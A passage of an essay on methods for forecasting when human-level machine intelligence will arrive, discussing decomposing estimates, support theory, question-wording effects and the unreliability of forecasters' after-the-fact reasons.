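The first four problems have very large numbers as answers, and most people have little feel for millions or billions. Splitting helped on five of the six problems of this kind. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives an average improvement of nearly fivefold, which is still very large.

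Splitting a problem into components made the estimates worse on three of the four problems with smaller answers. The worst result was for the Argentine immigration problem, where people were as unsure about each component as about the total, so splitting only gave them more chances to be wrong. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting a problem only if people are very uncertain about the answer and the parts are easier to estimate. The errors in the parts also shouldn't all tend in the same direction.

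A date for HLMI only partly meets these conditions. People are unsure of it, but the number of years is small. If HLMI is 18 years away, a direct guess that was wrong by a factor of 93, like the typical estimate of car accidents, would be about ten weeks or nearly 1,700 years. Few researchers would make such a mistake, so splitting helps less. Some inputs to a timeline meet the conditions better, such as the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI, an enormous number that hardly anyone could guess directly.

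Errors that all tend in the same direction may be the hardest to avoid, since the inputs to a timeline often depend on one another. The participants also used formulas that researchers had written for them, and the correct answers were in almanacs. But someone building a timeline model has to decide for herself which parts matter.

### Listing the ways it could happen

A forecaster can also split an event into the different ways it might happen. This has a predictable side effect, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described in 1994 in their support theory. According to the theory, people judge how likely an event is by weighing the evidence that comes to mind for it, called its support, against the support for the alternative:

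judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

People usually judge an event more likely when it is described in more detail, because each detail reminds them of something they had overlooked or makes the event easier to imagine.

In an invented example, a researcher considers whether HLMI will arrive by 2040. She has 2 units of support for it and 6 against, so she answers 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. If an interviewer first asks her to list ways it could happen, she thinks of larger versions of today's systems, a new learning method and AI that does AI research, and the support for it rises from 2 to 3.5. If the interviewer instead asks what could prevent it, she thinks of slow progress in robotics, a chip shortage and strict regulation, and the support against it rises from 6 to 9.

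| What she lists first | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Ways it could happen | 3.5 | 6 | 37% |
| Ways it could fail | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Both | 3.5 | 9 | 28% |

The interviewer can move her answer from 18% to 37% without telling her anything new. The same thing may have happened in ESPAI, where respondents were asked about particular jobs before they were asked about full automation of labor. The earlier questions may have worked like a list of ways full automation could fail.

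If a researcher gives a higher probability after listing reasons, the new forecast isn't necessarily less accurate. The list may have reminded the researcher that AI might speed up its own development. The theory predicts which way people will revise their forecasts, but not whether the revisions will make them more accurate. A poll that asks only for routes to HLMI will probably produce earlier dates than one that asks only for obstacles, and readers could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference of opinion.

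Asking for both lists reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because one list may be longer or more vivid than the other. An organiser could also ask for the probability of each route and check the total, which shouldn't exceed the probability of the event if the routes can't overlap.

### Reasons people invent afterwards

The discussion so far assumes that the reasons a forecaster gives are her real reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their judgments and give whatever explanation seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position when the researchers asked why they had chosen it.

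The question format in ESPAI affects answers much as the position of the stockings did. Respondents who are given years and asked for probabilities forecast later dates than those who are given probabilities and asked for years. A respondent who explains a late date will write about robots or data rather than the question format, since she saw only one format and can't know about its effect.

People in the forecasting tournaments also seemed not to describe their own methods very reliably. In the fourth year, forecasters could tick a box if they had considered a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the ticks and what the software found in the explanations. The ticks also predicted accuracy less well than the software did (0.15 against 0.33). Some of the mismatch is due to the software, which agreed only moderately with human readers (a correlation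 of 0.52). Some people may also have thought about past cases without writing about them.

In the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the reliability of such reports depends on what people have to report and when. People can describe quite well what they are thinking about while they work on a problem. They do much worse when asked later why they reached a conclusion, because they have forgotten some steps and never noticed others. By this account, a researcher who thinks aloud while choosing a year gives better evidence than one who fills in a comment box afterwards. Even so, she can report only what passes through her mind, so if 2043 simply occurs to her, she can't say where it came from.

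An experiment could test whether a reason affects people's forecasts. Suppose 200 respondents say that an AI system will be able to do a month of software work in about 23 months. They all explain that METR's time horizon has to double 5.8 times and doubles every four months. The organiser then shows a random half new evidence that the doubling time is eight months, and asks everyone again. If the trend determines their answers, the half who saw the evidence should now say about 46 months (5.8 × 8). If both halves still say about 23, their answers depended mostly on something other than the trend.

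A reason that a forecaster makes up after choosing a year can still be worth recording if it contains a claim about the world. If she writes "The time horizon doubles every four months", METR can measure whether that is true, whatever led her to write it. If it is false, readers know that this argument for her date fails. Others can hardly check a statement about her own thinking, such as "I was mainly influenced by the trend".

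A forecaster's date may be right even if her explanation for it is weak. If she got the year from a well-informed colleague, it may have a better basis than the reasons she gives, and readers would do better to look for the colleague's reasons.

### From months to decades

All the experiments on accuracy used questions whose answers researchers could check fairly soon. Questions in the 2019 tournament were open for 97 days on average, and the accountability experiment lasted ten months. None of these experiments shows whether giving reasons improves a forecast of AI several decades ahead.

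Studies of longer forecasts address a different question. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did. This suggests that knowledge can help with forecasting distant events, but not that writing down reasons makes a specialist's forecasts more accurate.

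The explanations tested in the tournaments were also rather short. They averaged 73 words in 2019, which someone can write in a few minutes. According to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, some forecasters spent longer preparing a talk than they typically spent on a tournament question with large prizes. They had little time for each question, since ten hours on each of thirty would take 300 hours. Giving reasons may improve accuracy more when it makes people investigate the subject for days or weeks, as timeline modellers do. Experiments on short explanations can't test that. To test it, an organiser would have to assign people to the longer work at random, because those who volunteer for it will differ from those who don't.
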